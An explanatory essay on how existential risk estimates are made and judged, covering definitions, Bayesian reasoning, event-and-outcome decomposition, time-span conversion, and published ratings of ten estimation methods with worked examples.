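# How to Estimate Existential Risk and Judge the Estimates: Weak Methods, Better Ones, and Why the Weak Ones Persist

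## What an existential risk estimate is and why it is hard to make

An existential risk estimate is the probability someone assigns to human extinction, or to a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, usually within a stated period such as the coming century. Philosophers, physicists, epidemiologists and risk analysts have produced such estimates, some for a single threat such as an asteroid impact and others for all threats combined. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a much-quoted estimate of about one in six for the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century.

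Nobody has observed six centuries like this one and seen a catastrophe in one of them, so estimators have to base a number like that on something else: the frequency of lesser disasters, a calculation that chains several steps together, a scientific model built for another purpose, or the judgement of people who have thought about the subject. Each of these needs a further argument to connect it to the catastrophe itself, and much of the disagreement over the figures is about that connection.

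### The terms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. An existential hazard is a particular threat, such as nuclear war, that could lead to either outcome. A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that need not lead to either.

Some authors define existential risk more broadly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, describe as the commonly used one, also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development, including some lasting dystopias in which people survive. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, also use a broader definition, but theirs includes any major catastrophe that people commonly associate with extinction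 or collapse. This breadth suits a review of methods, but it means that the figures they collected are not all estimates of the same outcome.

The same three researchers returned to the definition in *Existential Risk Assessment* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), part of an exchange with Seth Baum, a risk analyst at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. They point out that "existential catastrophe" can have a normative or a non-normative meaning. It is a matter of fact whether any humans are alive, but judging whether a surviving society has lost its desirable potential depends on what one finds desirable. Critics of Bostrom doubt that most people alive today would share his ideal. Two estimators could therefore agree about everything that will happen and still give different probabilities of an existential catastrophe.

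Readers also need to know whether a figure refers to the hazard or the outcome. A nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it is unlikely to cause extinction directly. The probability of a nuclear war is therefore only one part of an existential risk estimate, and a reader who mistakes it for the whole estimate will overstate the risk.

### Two meanings of probability

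Suppose a commuter records whether her bus is late on 200 mornings, and it is late on 20. On the frequentist account, the probability of a late bus is 10%, because a probability is how often an event happens when the same situation recurs many times. The figure describes the bus service, not the commuter's state of mind. It holds only while the mornings remain alike, so if the operator changes the timetable, she has to start counting again.

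In the Bayesian account, a probability is a degree of belief that a person revises as evidence comes in. Suppose a man thinks there is a 30% chance that a colleague has gone home. He rings her desk and gets no answer. If she has left, nobody will pick up; if she is still there, there is a 20% chance that she will miss the call. Bayes' theorem, the rule for such revisions, gives a new probability of 0.3 × 1 divided by (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 68%. The original 30% is his prior probability, the one he held before taking this evidence into account.

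The prior matters a great deal here. A second caller who began at 10% would reach only 36% after the same unanswered call. After three unanswered calls, if she was equally likely to miss each one, the first caller would be at 98% and the second at 93%. With plenty of evidence, people reach similar estimates even when their priors differ. There is very little evidence about existential risk, so, as Beard and colleagues observe, priors carry disproportionate weight in this field.

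A figure like one in six can only be a probability in the Bayesian sense, meaning a degree of belief, since there is no run of comparable centuries to count. It need not be arbitrary, because estimators should give their reasons, and others can then challenge those reasons or update the number. According to *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018), almost all scholars of existential risk accept this use of probability, while some policy makers in public health still prefer frequencies. In practice, a frequency of volcanic eruptions or laboratory accidents often goes into a calculation whose other inputs are judgements.

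### Why the number is hard to produce

Neither human extinction nor a permanent collapse of global civilisation has ever happened. The astronomer Carl Sagan remarked that theories about the end of the world are "not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Baum concludes that past event data cannot quantify the risk because the most severe catastrophes have never occurred.

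For some hazards, data supply part of the answer. Geological evidence and telescope observations help us estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, such as the one about ten kilometres across that left the Chicxulub crater 66 million years ago. They cannot settle whether people would survive the aftermath, and scholars disagree about that. For weapons made from engineered pathogens, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, found no historical record of a catastrophe of that size, so they used expert surveys, earlier risk assessments and toy models (deliberately simple calculations that stand in for a complex process). They offered the results as initial guesses or rough orders of magnitude.

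Short records mislead even where a hazard has some history. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid of a certain size with a true chance of striking of 0.004 in any year. A hundred-year record would have about a two-in-three chance of containing no strikes, and an analyst who only counted strikes would then estimate the rate as zero. Analysts usually make up for the lack of precedent by using a proxy, such as smaller events of the same type or near misses, or by pooling the judgements of several experts. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, for example, uses documented nuclear close calls as a proxy for nuclear war, though it acknowledges that too few years have passed since the Cold War to infer much about the present level of risk.

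A catastrophe on this scale would also affect many systems at once, and the chain of effects can be long. In a nuclear war, for example, burning cities and oilfields send smoke into the upper atmosphere, the smoke blocks sunlight for years, crops fail, and famine follows. Scientists already disagree about the smoke. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite Xia and colleagues, who estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, and Reisner and colleagues, who predict less soot and less severe outcomes.

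Beyond the famine itself, an estimator has to consider whether food and power supplies would hold, how governments would respond, and whether the weakened world could deal with the next threat. After a nuclear war, for example, the world might not have the resources to divert an asteroid. Yet most studies assess each hazard separately. Estimators handle the complexity by decomposition, in which they split the path to catastrophe into steps, judge the probability of each step and combine the results. If the list of steps is poor, the estimate will be poor too.

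The historical record also has a bias that more research cannot fix, because only survivors can read it. If a thousand planets each had a young civilisation facing a 50% chance of annihilation over some long period, about 500 would survive, and historians on all 500 would find no annihilation in their past. If the chance were 1%, about 990 would survive, and their historians would find the same. Historians on a surviving planet therefore cannot use the absence of a past annihilation to tell whether the risk was 50% or 1%.

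This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some pasts would have left nobody to observe them. Researchers also call its effect on the record an "anthropic shadow". Beard and colleagues found that most of the estimates drawn from historical data ignore it. One remedy is to compare humanity's record with others that do not depend on human survival. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) compare the survival of *Homo sapiens* with the extinction rates of other mammals and the frequency of mass extinctions, and argue that survivorship bias is unlikely to overturn their result. The result covers only natural causes, and there is no comparable set of species for hazards that people have created in the last century.

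Existential risk estimates are also hard to check. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days can later count how many were wet. If about thirty were, she is well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities she states match how often the events occur. A forecast of extinction by the end of the century resolves only once, probably after the forecaster has died. Humanity's survival would not refute an estimate of one in six, which already implies that survival is more likely, and after an extinction no one would be left to score the forecast. The forecasting website Metaculus has a question on human extinction by 2100, and it has to ask users to answer in good faith because it cannot reward accuracy on this question as it does on others.

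Researchers try to get around this by testing people on near-term questions and giving more weight to those who do well. The best-known test subjects are superforecasters, people selected for an outstanding record on short-range questions, but Beard and colleagues note that their success diminished significantly on events more than 12 months away. Nobody yet knows whether that reflects a limit of the forecasters or of long-range prediction in general. A good record on next year's events is some evidence of careful thinking, but we can only guess how far it carries over to questions about the next hundred years.

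Finally, an estimate can change the risk it describes. If governments believe a high figure and act on it, the catastrophe becomes less likely, and a warning that worked may later look like a false alarm. A low figure could have the opposite effect. Climate scientists handle this by giving separate results for different paths of future emissions. When an estimate has no such breakdown, Beard and colleagues read it as assuming "business as usual", with people working to reduce the risk about as hard as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect this assumption overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better policy. But they allow that economic development may make global systems more fragile, in which case the assumption would understate the risk.

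Despite these obstacles, Beard and colleagues argue for estimating the risk, because somebody has to decide which hazards deserve money and attention, and whether a technology that lowers one risk while raising another is worth having. Two years earlier, Rowe and Beard were more cautious, writing that an erroneous or overconfident figure may lead to a worse outcome than no assessment. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that an estimate's value depends on how well it was made.

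### The research on methods

Few studies compare ways of estimating existential risk. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Risk Analysis*, complained that researchers and commissions kept calling the risk of extinction high although none of their estimates rested on a rigorous method suited to the task. They evaluated several methods, from asking people for a probability to having a computer work through large numbers of possible worlds. They proposed using the methods together and showing all the results to a panel of experts before asking the panel for an overall judgement.

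Thomas Rowe and Simon Beard wrote a 2018 working paper on the subject for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and later published the 2020 review with James Fox. The working paper's appendix explains how they found the probability claims. They started from three catalogues: Bruce Schneier's 2015 reading list on existential risk, the bibliography of Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's 2015 report on global challenges, and an early version of the Doomsday Database, a semi-automated system for finding relevant publications. They then followed up the works cited there and consulted colleagues in Cambridge and elsewhere.

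This kind of search is good at finding the figures that people in the field pass around, which are the ones Beard and colleagues wanted to examine. It is less good for measuring proportions. They report that 45% of their sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on artificial intelligence. But their collection began from three lists and grew by recommendation, so other lists might have produced a different percentage.

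There is also less independent evidence behind the published figures than the totals in the 2020 review suggest. Its summary gives 67 claims across 13 kinds of hazard, while its body text refers to 66 sources, and neither number is a count of separate publications. A single informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford appears under five source numbers, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's article appears under two.

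The review covers the probability of a threat but not its severity, so some of the claims concern extinction, others concern a lesser disaster, and in a few the severity is unspecified. Beard and colleagues compare ten methods, rating them informally for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility and usefulness, and find that no single method is best. The finding they call more important is that, in many cases, members of the field still frequently invoke claims "based on poor implementations of these methods", although more robust estimates exist.

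They support this with examples but don't count good and bad citations, so the charge is the judgement of three informed readers. One example is the volcanologist Robert Decker's 1990 estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt. Researchers on existential risk cite it widely, but volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic, and it is higher than most other available estimates. Beard and colleagues find better practice in work on pandemics and space weather, and in Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum's studies of nuclear war, but they add that writers on existential risk still repeat bad or even discredited science in each of these areas.

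## Stating the event, the time span and the purpose

Suppose a speaker at a conference says that the risk from nuclear war is 5%. Her listeners cannot judge that figure until they know what event it refers to, what time span it covers and what purpose it serves. She might mean the chance that a war starts, that it kills a billion people, or that it leaves no survivors. The 5% might cover the next ten years or the rest of the century. She might want a rough figure to start a discussion, or an accurate one to set a budget. An estimator has to settle all three questions before choosing a method.

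### The event

People could survive most of the events that worry researchers. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute therefore splits the probability of an existential catastrophe from a particular hazard into two parts:

P(existential catastrophe) = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the initial event happens, such as the start of a nuclear war. P2 is the probability that the event, if it happens, is severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe. To find P2, the estimator draws up a probability distribution for the event's severity, S, and adds up the probability at or above the threshold, T, the lowest level of harm that counts as an existential catastrophe. That is, P2 = P(S ≥ T).

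The two parts require different research. An analyst working on P1 might study political crises and false alarms. For P2 she needs to know how well the survivors would cope, including whether they could grow food and keep order.

In an example with invented numbers, an analyst puts the chance of a nuclear war this century at 20%. She measures severity by the share of the world's population that dies, and her severity distribution gives the values of P2 below.

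| Threshold: share of world population killed | P2 | P1 × P2 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 40% | 8% |
| At least 50% | 10% | 2% |
| At least 90% | 1% | 0.2% |
| At least 99% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

Her beliefs about war are the same in every row, yet the top figure is 400 times the bottom one.

To choose a row, she would have to know how many deaths civilisation could recover from, and nobody knows that. She should therefore give the threshold a probability distribution, as she does for severity. Say she thinks there is a 50% chance that recovery becomes impossible only when 99% of people die, a 40% chance that the threshold is 90%, and a 10% chance that it is 50%. P2 is then 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.45%, and the final estimate is 0.29%. More than two-thirds of that comes from the 10% chance that civilisation is much more fragile than she expects. If she had used only the threshold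 she thinks most likely, 99%, her estimate would have been 0.02%.

Published thresholds vary widely, even for the less severe category of global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that sets it at a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people. The second death toll is 80 times the first.

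*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, gives separate probabilities for two levels of harm. An "infinite impact" is either the end of all human life or a collapse into great suffering from which civilisation does not recover. The "infinite threshold" is a lower level, at which the harm is large enough to set off a chain of events that could lead to a collapse and later to an infinite impact. For nuclear war over the next 100 years, Pamlin and Armstrong give a 5% chance of reaching the infinite threshold and a 0.005% chance of an infinite impact.

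Someone who hears only the 5% will form a very different idea of the danger from someone who hears only the 0.005%, though both figures come from the same report. Together, Pamlin and Armstrong's figures imply that only one in a thousand wars bad enough to start the chain would end in extinction or permanent collapse. An analyst who agreed with them about the likelihood of such a war, but thought one in ten would end that way, would get 0.5% instead of 0.005%.

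Baum's formula fits sudden, separate events best. Climate change has no starting date, so an estimator can set P1 close to 1 and focus entirely on severity. Catastrophes can also overlap. If a war began during a terrible pandemic, the world would be less able to recover, so P2 for the war would be higher than an analyst would estimate by studying the war alone.

### Which outcomes count

A death toll is one way to set the threshold, but it leaves out some outcomes that worry people in this field. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) compares definitions based on extinction, lost value, lost expected value (the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities) and lost potential. An event can meet one of these definitions but not another.

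Extinction, apparently the simplest of these events, still needs a more careful definition. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can count. If our descendants slowly evolved into another species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, although nothing bad would have happened. Greaves therefore defines the event as the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. This definition still excludes a war that leaves a small population living at subsistence level for the rest of its existence.

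To separate the other definitions, Greaves imagines a brutal world dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. If an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of most of the future's value, the takeover is about 99% likely to be one, but nobody can be sure on the day it happens. If it is a loss of expected value, the takeover is a catastrophe straight away, even if a revolution later succeeds, because it makes the outlook so much worse. If it is a loss of potential, where potential means the best future that is still possible, the takeover is not a catastrophe, because a good future remains possible.

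Greaves argues that "potential" is best read as equivalent to expected value. Her preferred definition is the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She accepts that "large" is vague and that either 90% or 50% would be reasonable.

These distinctions can change the final estimate considerably. For example, an estimator might give a 1% chance of extinction this century, a 2% chance of a permanent collapse that falls short of extinction, and a 4% chance of a dictatorship like the one above. Her estimate of existential risk is 1% if only extinction counts, 3% if permanent collapse counts too, and 7% on Greaves's definition, which also includes the dictatorship.

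The 7% also depends on a view about what makes a future good. Beard and colleagues made this point in their reply to Baum, where they separated the normative meaning of "existential catastrophe" from the factual one. Greaves adds that people disagree even about how bad extinction would be. Some give so much priority to preventing suffering, or think humans do so much harm to other species, that they would not see humanity's early end as a great loss.

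Greaves doubts that a purely factual definition would be better, because people with different values would then agree on which events count but still disagree about how bad they are. For someone estimating a probability, a factual definition seems worth that drawback, because two analysts can work on the chance of extinction, or of a world dictatorship that lasts a century, without first agreeing on ethics. Greaves suggests something similar for scientific work, which is to keep the value judgement in the general concept and use that concept to choose particular events for separate, more factual study.

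### The time span

Some authors give a risk per year and others a risk per century, so readers often have to convert. If the probability of a catastrophe is p in every year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through a hundred is (1 − p)^100. The risk over the century is whatever remains:

century risk = 1 − (1 − p)^100

A risk of 0.2% a year comes to about 18% a century. Multiplying the annual risk by 100 gives 20%, which is close enough for most purposes, but this shortcut fails at higher rates. At 1% a year, it gives 100%, when the correct answer is 63%.

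The same reasoning works in reverse. Ord's one in six for a century equals a constant risk of about 0.18% a year, or 5% over 30 years. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires federal officials to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over a 30-year period, as Willis and colleagues (2024) explain in the RAND report *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. Ord's figure would look about three times too high if an official compared it with a 30-year estimate without converting it. Deadlines such as "by 2100" cause a similar problem, because the period is shorter when someone repeats the figure in a later year.

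Over very long periods, the difference between the risk in one century and the cumulative risk becomes enormous. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows this with an example from Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there will be about 10^16 future lives, so Bostrom reasons that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that this calculation works only if the cut applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. Such a cut sounds tiny but would be an extraordinary achievement. If the risk is the same in every century, humanity would need to get it down to about two in a million per century, nearly 100,000 times lower than one in six, to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long.

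Thorstad's calculation, like the conversion formula, assumes a constant rate. This is reasonable for asteroid impacts, which do not depend on what people do, at least until someone can deflect them, but not when technology or politics is changing the danger. Some writers accept what Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. Suppose the risk is 0.5% a year for 20 years and 0.05% a year for the next 80. The century risk is then about 13%, but assuming that today's rate continues gives 39%. When the rate changes, an analyst has to multiply together each year's chance of survival to find the chance of surviving the century.

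Pamlin and Armstrong give extreme climate change a 0.01% chance of an infinite impact, twice their figure for nuclear war, but the climate figure covers 200 years and the nuclear figure covers 100. Spread evenly, the climate risk would be 0.005% per century, the same as nuclear war. But warming builds up over time, so an even spread is probably wrong, and more of the risk may fall in the second century.

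A rate per year makes little sense for a danger that people face once. During the development of the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller's rough calculations suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end human life. A later study concluded that he was wrong. The uncertainty was about whether physics allowed such a fire, and the first explosion would have settled that for bombs of that kind.

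An analyst who is unsure of the annual rate should convert each possible rate to a risk over the century and then average the results. Say she thinks it equally likely that a hazard carries a risk of 2% a year and that it carries none. A rate of 2% gives 87% over the century and a rate of zero gives zero, so her estimate should be about 43%. If she averaged the rates first, she would get 1% a year, which the formula converts to 63% a century, and that is too high.

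The order matters most when the range is wide. Rowe and Beard quote a study by Barrett and colleagues that estimated, with 90% confidence, that the annual probability of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. If those rates held for a century, the probability would be between 0.1% and 99.9%. Even 99.9% would be the probability of a war, which an analyst would still have to multiply by P2 to get an existential risk.

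### The purpose

An estimate can be accurate enough for one use but too rough for another. Rowe and Beard distinguish between using estimates to predict, to rank priorities and to coordinate people's efforts.

Prediction is the most demanding purpose. An official who wants to know whether a safety measure is worth its cost needs a probability for the catastrophe and another for the effect of the measure. If the first is ten times too high, the expected benefit will be too. She also has to specify the kind of reduction. Thorstad distinguishes relative reductions, which remove a fraction of the existing risk, from absolute ones, which subtract a fixed amount. If the risk starts at one in six, a relative cut of 1% leaves 16.5%, while an absolute cut of one percentage point leaves 15.7%, so the absolute cut has about six times the benefit.

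Rowe and Beard say that to rank priorities, it may be enough to know that one catastrophe is more likely than another. If one hazard has a probability between 1% and 10%, and another is certainly below 0.01%, a policy maker can rank them without a better estimate of either. This helps less when the ranges overlap, as they often do for existential risks. Knowing which risk is more likely also isn't enough to decide where to spend money, since the smaller risk may be much cheaper to reduce.

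Estimates used for coordination need the least accuracy, because they only have to be figures that enough people can accept. Such a figure may be a placeholder that lets researchers get on with other parts of a problem, or an upper or lower limit that everyone agrees on. Pamlin and Armstrong, for example, called their numbers placeholders and hoped that publishing them would encourage others to produce better ones. They also left out hazards that nobody can do anything about, such as nearby gamma-ray bursts, because they wanted to promote action. That makes sense for a campaign, but it means nobody can add up their figures to get the total risk to humanity.

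An estimate made for one purpose can mislead when it is used for another. Rowe and Beard call a claim "in context" when it directly helps to decide how much to spend on reducing a risk, and "out of context" when its author wants it for something else, such as drawing attention to a problem or choosing a discount rate, the rate at which an economist gives less weight to benefits further in the future. An economist may include a small yearly chance of extinction in a discount rate only because the calculation requires a number. A later author who quotes that number as a finding about extinction is relying on an accuracy that the economist never tried to achieve.

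### What to write down

Anyone publishing an estimate should therefore state:

- the hazard and the outcome, with a severity threshold that another analyst could apply;
- whether the probability is for the initial event (P1), for the outcome if that event happens (P2), or for both together;
- the first and last year it covers, and how the risk changes between them;
- what the figure is for, and how large an error that use can tolerate.

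## Choosing a method

After settling the event, the time span and the purpose, an estimator still has to choose a method. She could count past eruptions, diagram the causes or convene a panel of experts, and the work could take an afternoon or a year. Beard and colleagues compare ten methods on four criteria.

### The four criteria

Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence. A rigorous method can draw on many kinds of information and expertise, suitably combines them into a final judgement, and makes it easy to add new information later. An estimate of pandemic risk that relied on a single virologist, even an excellent one, would draw on too narrow a range of information and expertise.

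The second criterion is how well a method handles uncertainty. A method does this well if it lets the estimator say how confident she is, does not ignore or compound sources of uncertainty, and helps her notice and correct her biases.

A method's accessibility is how easily the people who estimate existential risk can use it. Most of them are individuals or small groups, from several disciplines. Accessibility depends on how long a reasonable attempt takes, how much expertise the lead researcher needs, and whether there are other obstacles.

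The last criterion, utility, covers what other people can do with the result. Scientists and non-scientists should both find it credible and get useful figures from it. Ideally, they also learn something about the risk and how to manage it, which they could not learn from a bare "2%".

Beard and colleagues do not treat the four as equally important. A campaigner and an insurer would weigh them differently.

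### The ratings

The scale runs from Very Low to High, and an asterisk appears to mark ratings Beard and colleagues were less confident in. They call structured elicitation "enhanced solicitation."

| Method | What the estimator does | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reasons from general facts, such as humanity's place in its own history | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
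| Extrapolation and toy models | Projects past events forward, or combines a few simple steps | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Works back from a failure to its causes through "and" and "or" gates | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | Links variables whose probabilities depend on one another, and updates them together | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapted large-scale models | Applies an existing scientific model to more extreme outcomes | High | High | Very Low | High |
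| Individual opinion | States one person's judgement | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Takes the average or median of many judgements | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | Combines judgements, giving some people's more weight | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Prepares experts, or has them exchange reasons and revise their answers | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
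| Prediction markets | Reads a probability from the price at which people trade bets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

Every method scores Low or Very Low on at least one criterion. Bayesian networks, adapted large-scale models and structured elicitation score best overall, but all three are hard to use. To build a Bayesian network, the modeller has to supply a probability for every conditional relationship in it. Adapting a large-scale model, such as a climate model, without spoiling it requires thorough knowledge of that model. Structured elicitation takes technical skill and enough money to bring the experts together.

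In his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Seth Baum observes that methods that do well on rigour, uncertainty and utility tend to do badly on accessibility. The first three criteria describe the quality of the results, and accessibility describes how easy the method is to use.

By a rough calculation, less accessible methods tend to score higher on quality. If Very Low counts as 0, Low as 1, Medium as 2 and High as 3, with split ratings halfway between, the three quality criteria add up to at most 9. The three methods with High accessibility average 1.8, the three with Medium average 4.3, and the three with Low average 5.8. The only method with Very Low accessibility, adapting a large-scale model, scores 9.

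A method that takes more effort isn't always better. Weighted aggregation is harder to use than an ordinary survey but is rated no higher on any criterion. It usually weights experts by how well they answer questions with known answers, and experts who do well on those may not be better at estimating existential risk.

Beard and colleagues also seem to undervalue fault trees, one of the more accessible methods. They name toy models and opinion surveys as the best of these methods, but in their own table fault trees match surveys on three criteria and score higher on utility.

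In their reply to Baum, Beard and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but argue that the field could easily improve on both. The two positions are compatible, because Baum compares one method with another, while the reply is partly about using the same method better. For example, publishing one's own opinion is among the least demanding methods in the table, but a researcher could do it much better after a few hours of training on free tools, which Beard and colleagues note is enough for most people to learn to give reliable estimates of their own uncertainty. She could also divide the risk into separate threats, judge each one and write down her reasons, which might make it easier to settle on a figure.

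Beard and colleagues found that researchers very often pass up such improvements, which they attribute mainly to researchers protecting their reputations. If this is right, few researchers have to trade effort against quality, because that trade-off only constrains people who already get full value from their effort.

### How far to trust the ratings

Baum's pattern comes from Beard and colleagues' ratings, so it is only as reliable as those ratings. They are informal judgements, and the evaluators did not always agree. The table gives only an overall verdict, and some evaluators judged weighted aggregation slightly more favourably than it suggests.

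Two of the three researchers, Rowe and Beard, had already scored eight methods as Low, Medium or High in their 2018 working paper. Six of these have a close counterpart in the 2020 table. Each cell below gives the 2018 rating, then the 2020 rating.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Simplicity, later accessibility | Ease of communication and use, later utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | High → Low | Low → Low | High → High | Medium → Low |
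| Individual opinion | Low → Low/Medium | High → Very Low | High → High | High → Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium → Medium | Low → Low | High → Medium | High → Low |
| Weighted aggregation (2018: Cooke's "classical approach") | High → Low/Medium | High → Low | Medium → Low | Medium → Low |
| Structured elicitation (2018: the Delphi method) | High → High/Medium | High → Medium | Low → Low | High → Medium |
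| Prediction markets | Medium → Medium | Medium → Low | Medium → Medium | Medium → Low |

The remaining two methods, modelling and superforecasting, have no single counterpart in the later review. Rowe and Beard rated modelling High for rigour and Medium for everything else, and the later review splits it into several methods. They rated superforecasting Low for simplicity and Medium for everything else, and the later review discusses it under both weighted aggregation and structured elicitation.

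Of the 24 pairs in the table, the rating fell in 15, stayed the same in eight and rose in one. Some of these changes come from new definitions. In 2018, rigour meant how arbitrary a probability was and how far the estimator had used scientific techniques to make it accurate. A count of past eruptions scores well by that definition. By 2020, rigour also required a broad range of information and a suitable route to the final judgement. A count of eruptions scores less well on these criteria because it uses one kind of evidence and leaves open whether people would survive. The later review also put extrapolation in the same row as toy models.

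These changes explain most of the fall from High to Low. Rowe and Beard's opinion of extrapolation probably changed less than the rating did, since the text of the 2018 paper already says the method has limited appeal for estimating existential risk.

Oddly, under the new definition, one person's opinion now scores slightly higher for rigour than extrapolation from data. In 2018 Rowe and Beard had sketched a "hierarchy of evidence" that generally put recorded frequencies above expert opinion, pooled opinions above a single expert's, and an intuitive guess at the bottom. The reversal is defensible when the data cover a different event from the one being estimated. Someone who has read widely about food supplies may have a better idea of whether civilisation would survive a supervolcano than someone who only knows how often supervolcanoes erupt.

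The changed definitions explain less about individual opinion, whose uncertainty rating fell from the top of the scale to the bottom. The 2018 criterion gave credit for producing useful results when little is known, and one person can always produce a number. The 2020 criterion removed that and added a test for bias, so a lower rating makes sense. But a survey can also produce a number when little is known, and Rowe and Beard rated surveys Low. It is hard to see how one person's opinion could handle uncertainty better than many opinions combined, so the 2018 rating looks like a mistake. The later table puts surveys one step above individuals, which is more plausible.

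Weighted aggregation's ratings fell on all four criteria for a different reason. Rowe and Beard said in 2018 that it was ill suited to existential risk, but they apparently rated it on its record in other fields. All six methods' ratings fell in the last column, which fits the stricter definition of utility, since a result now had to be credible to scientists as well as easy to communicate.

Beard and colleagues also applied an uneven standard in their 2020 ratings. Their High marks for adapted models apply to "well-executed applications", and they are sceptical of attempts with fewer resources. Nobody had yet applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk, so they rated that method on its promise. But they marked individual opinion down partly because the people who give opinions seldom train themselves or state their uncertainty. The table therefore compares hard methods at their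 best with easy methods as people ordinarily use them, which exaggerates the difference.

Repeating the rough calculation with all eight of the 2018 ratings gives averages of 6.3 for the simplest methods, 7 for the middle group and 7.5 for the most complex. The averages still rise with complexity, but much less steeply, so more demanding methods probably give better results, though by less than the 2020 table implies. The accessibility column changes least, with only two of its six ratings moving, each by one step. The table is therefore a better guide to how hard a method is to use than to how good its results will be.

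### One method or all of them

*Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2013) uses a longer list of nine criteria. Two are the effort required from the people who supply the probabilities and the effort required to set up the method and keep it current. Two more are whether the method can model human extinction and whether it can use scientific estimates of the events that contribute to it. The other five are the transparency of the inputs and outputs, acceptability to academics, credibility and usefulness to policy makers, ease of explanation to non-experts, and accuracy in other contexts.

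None of the nine is specifically about handling uncertainty, which is a serious gap in this field. On the other hand, Beard and colleagues' four criteria do not directly include a method's accuracy in other contexts, which is a pity because existential risk estimates are so hard to check.

Tonn and Stiefel found strengths and weaknesses in each of their seven methods. They propose giving all the results to a panel of experts, which would let the methods complement one another. Some methods identify the causes of extinction, for example by scanning published research for relevant factors or by writing out scenarios, and others use causes to estimate probabilities.

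Beard and colleagues object that such a panel would merge very different perspectives on the problem, losing insight and introducing bias. It would also add work and might discourage researchers from doing empirical studies at all. In 2018, Rowe and Beard had also worried that people would take a result from a context where its method works and apply it in one where it doesn't.

The loss of diversity seems avoidable. Suppose a fault tree puts a risk at 0.1%, a survey puts it at 5%, and the panel settles on 2%. The most informative finding is that the two methods disagree by a factor of 50, and a reader who sees only the 2% misses it. If the panel publishes all three numbers, she can ask why the methods disagree. The panel also needs to know where the inputs came from. If the probabilities in the fault tree came from the people who answered the survey, the panel has only one source of evidence.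 The objection about cost is harder to answer, and it is probably decisive for most small groups.

Beard and colleagues prefer that each researcher choose the method that suits her circumstances. They observe that the choice now depends mostly on the hazard, and think it should depend more on the team's resources, whether the work is for science or policy, and how people will use the findings. They also think most of the methods could be used far more widely. Their one general recommendation is for more structured elicitation, which they suggest for any update of Pamlin and Armstrong's report and for the risk from artificial intelligence, where unstructured surveys were the norm.

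### Three cases

A lone researcher with a week should first look for a careful existing estimate. If she still needs her own, she has time for a toy model or a considered judgement. For a hazard with a record, such as supervolcanoes, she could take the eruption rate from several published studies and use her own judgement only for the chance that civilisation would not recover. For a hazard with no record, she would have to break the path to catastrophe into steps and judge each one. In both cases she should spend a few hours on calibration training first, give ranges, and write down her reasons so that others can use her figure as a starting point. She should not try to adjust the output of a climate model in the remaining time.

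With a year and a budget, a team can use the methods at the top of the table. If scientists have a good model of a lesser version of the event, as they do for influenza and asteroid impacts, the team should recruit them. Most of the thorough work of this kind has come from people outside the field of existential risk, who may know less about it, so a joint team makes sense. If no such model exists and the causes affect one another, a Bayesian network is a better choice, and structured elicitation can supply probabilities where data are missing.

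Elicitation takes considerable planning. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for a multi-method forecasting programme, has sections on motivating participants, choosing elicitation tools and scoring rules, preparing people for the peculiarities of the subject, and managing information hazards, the dangers of spreading true but harmful information.

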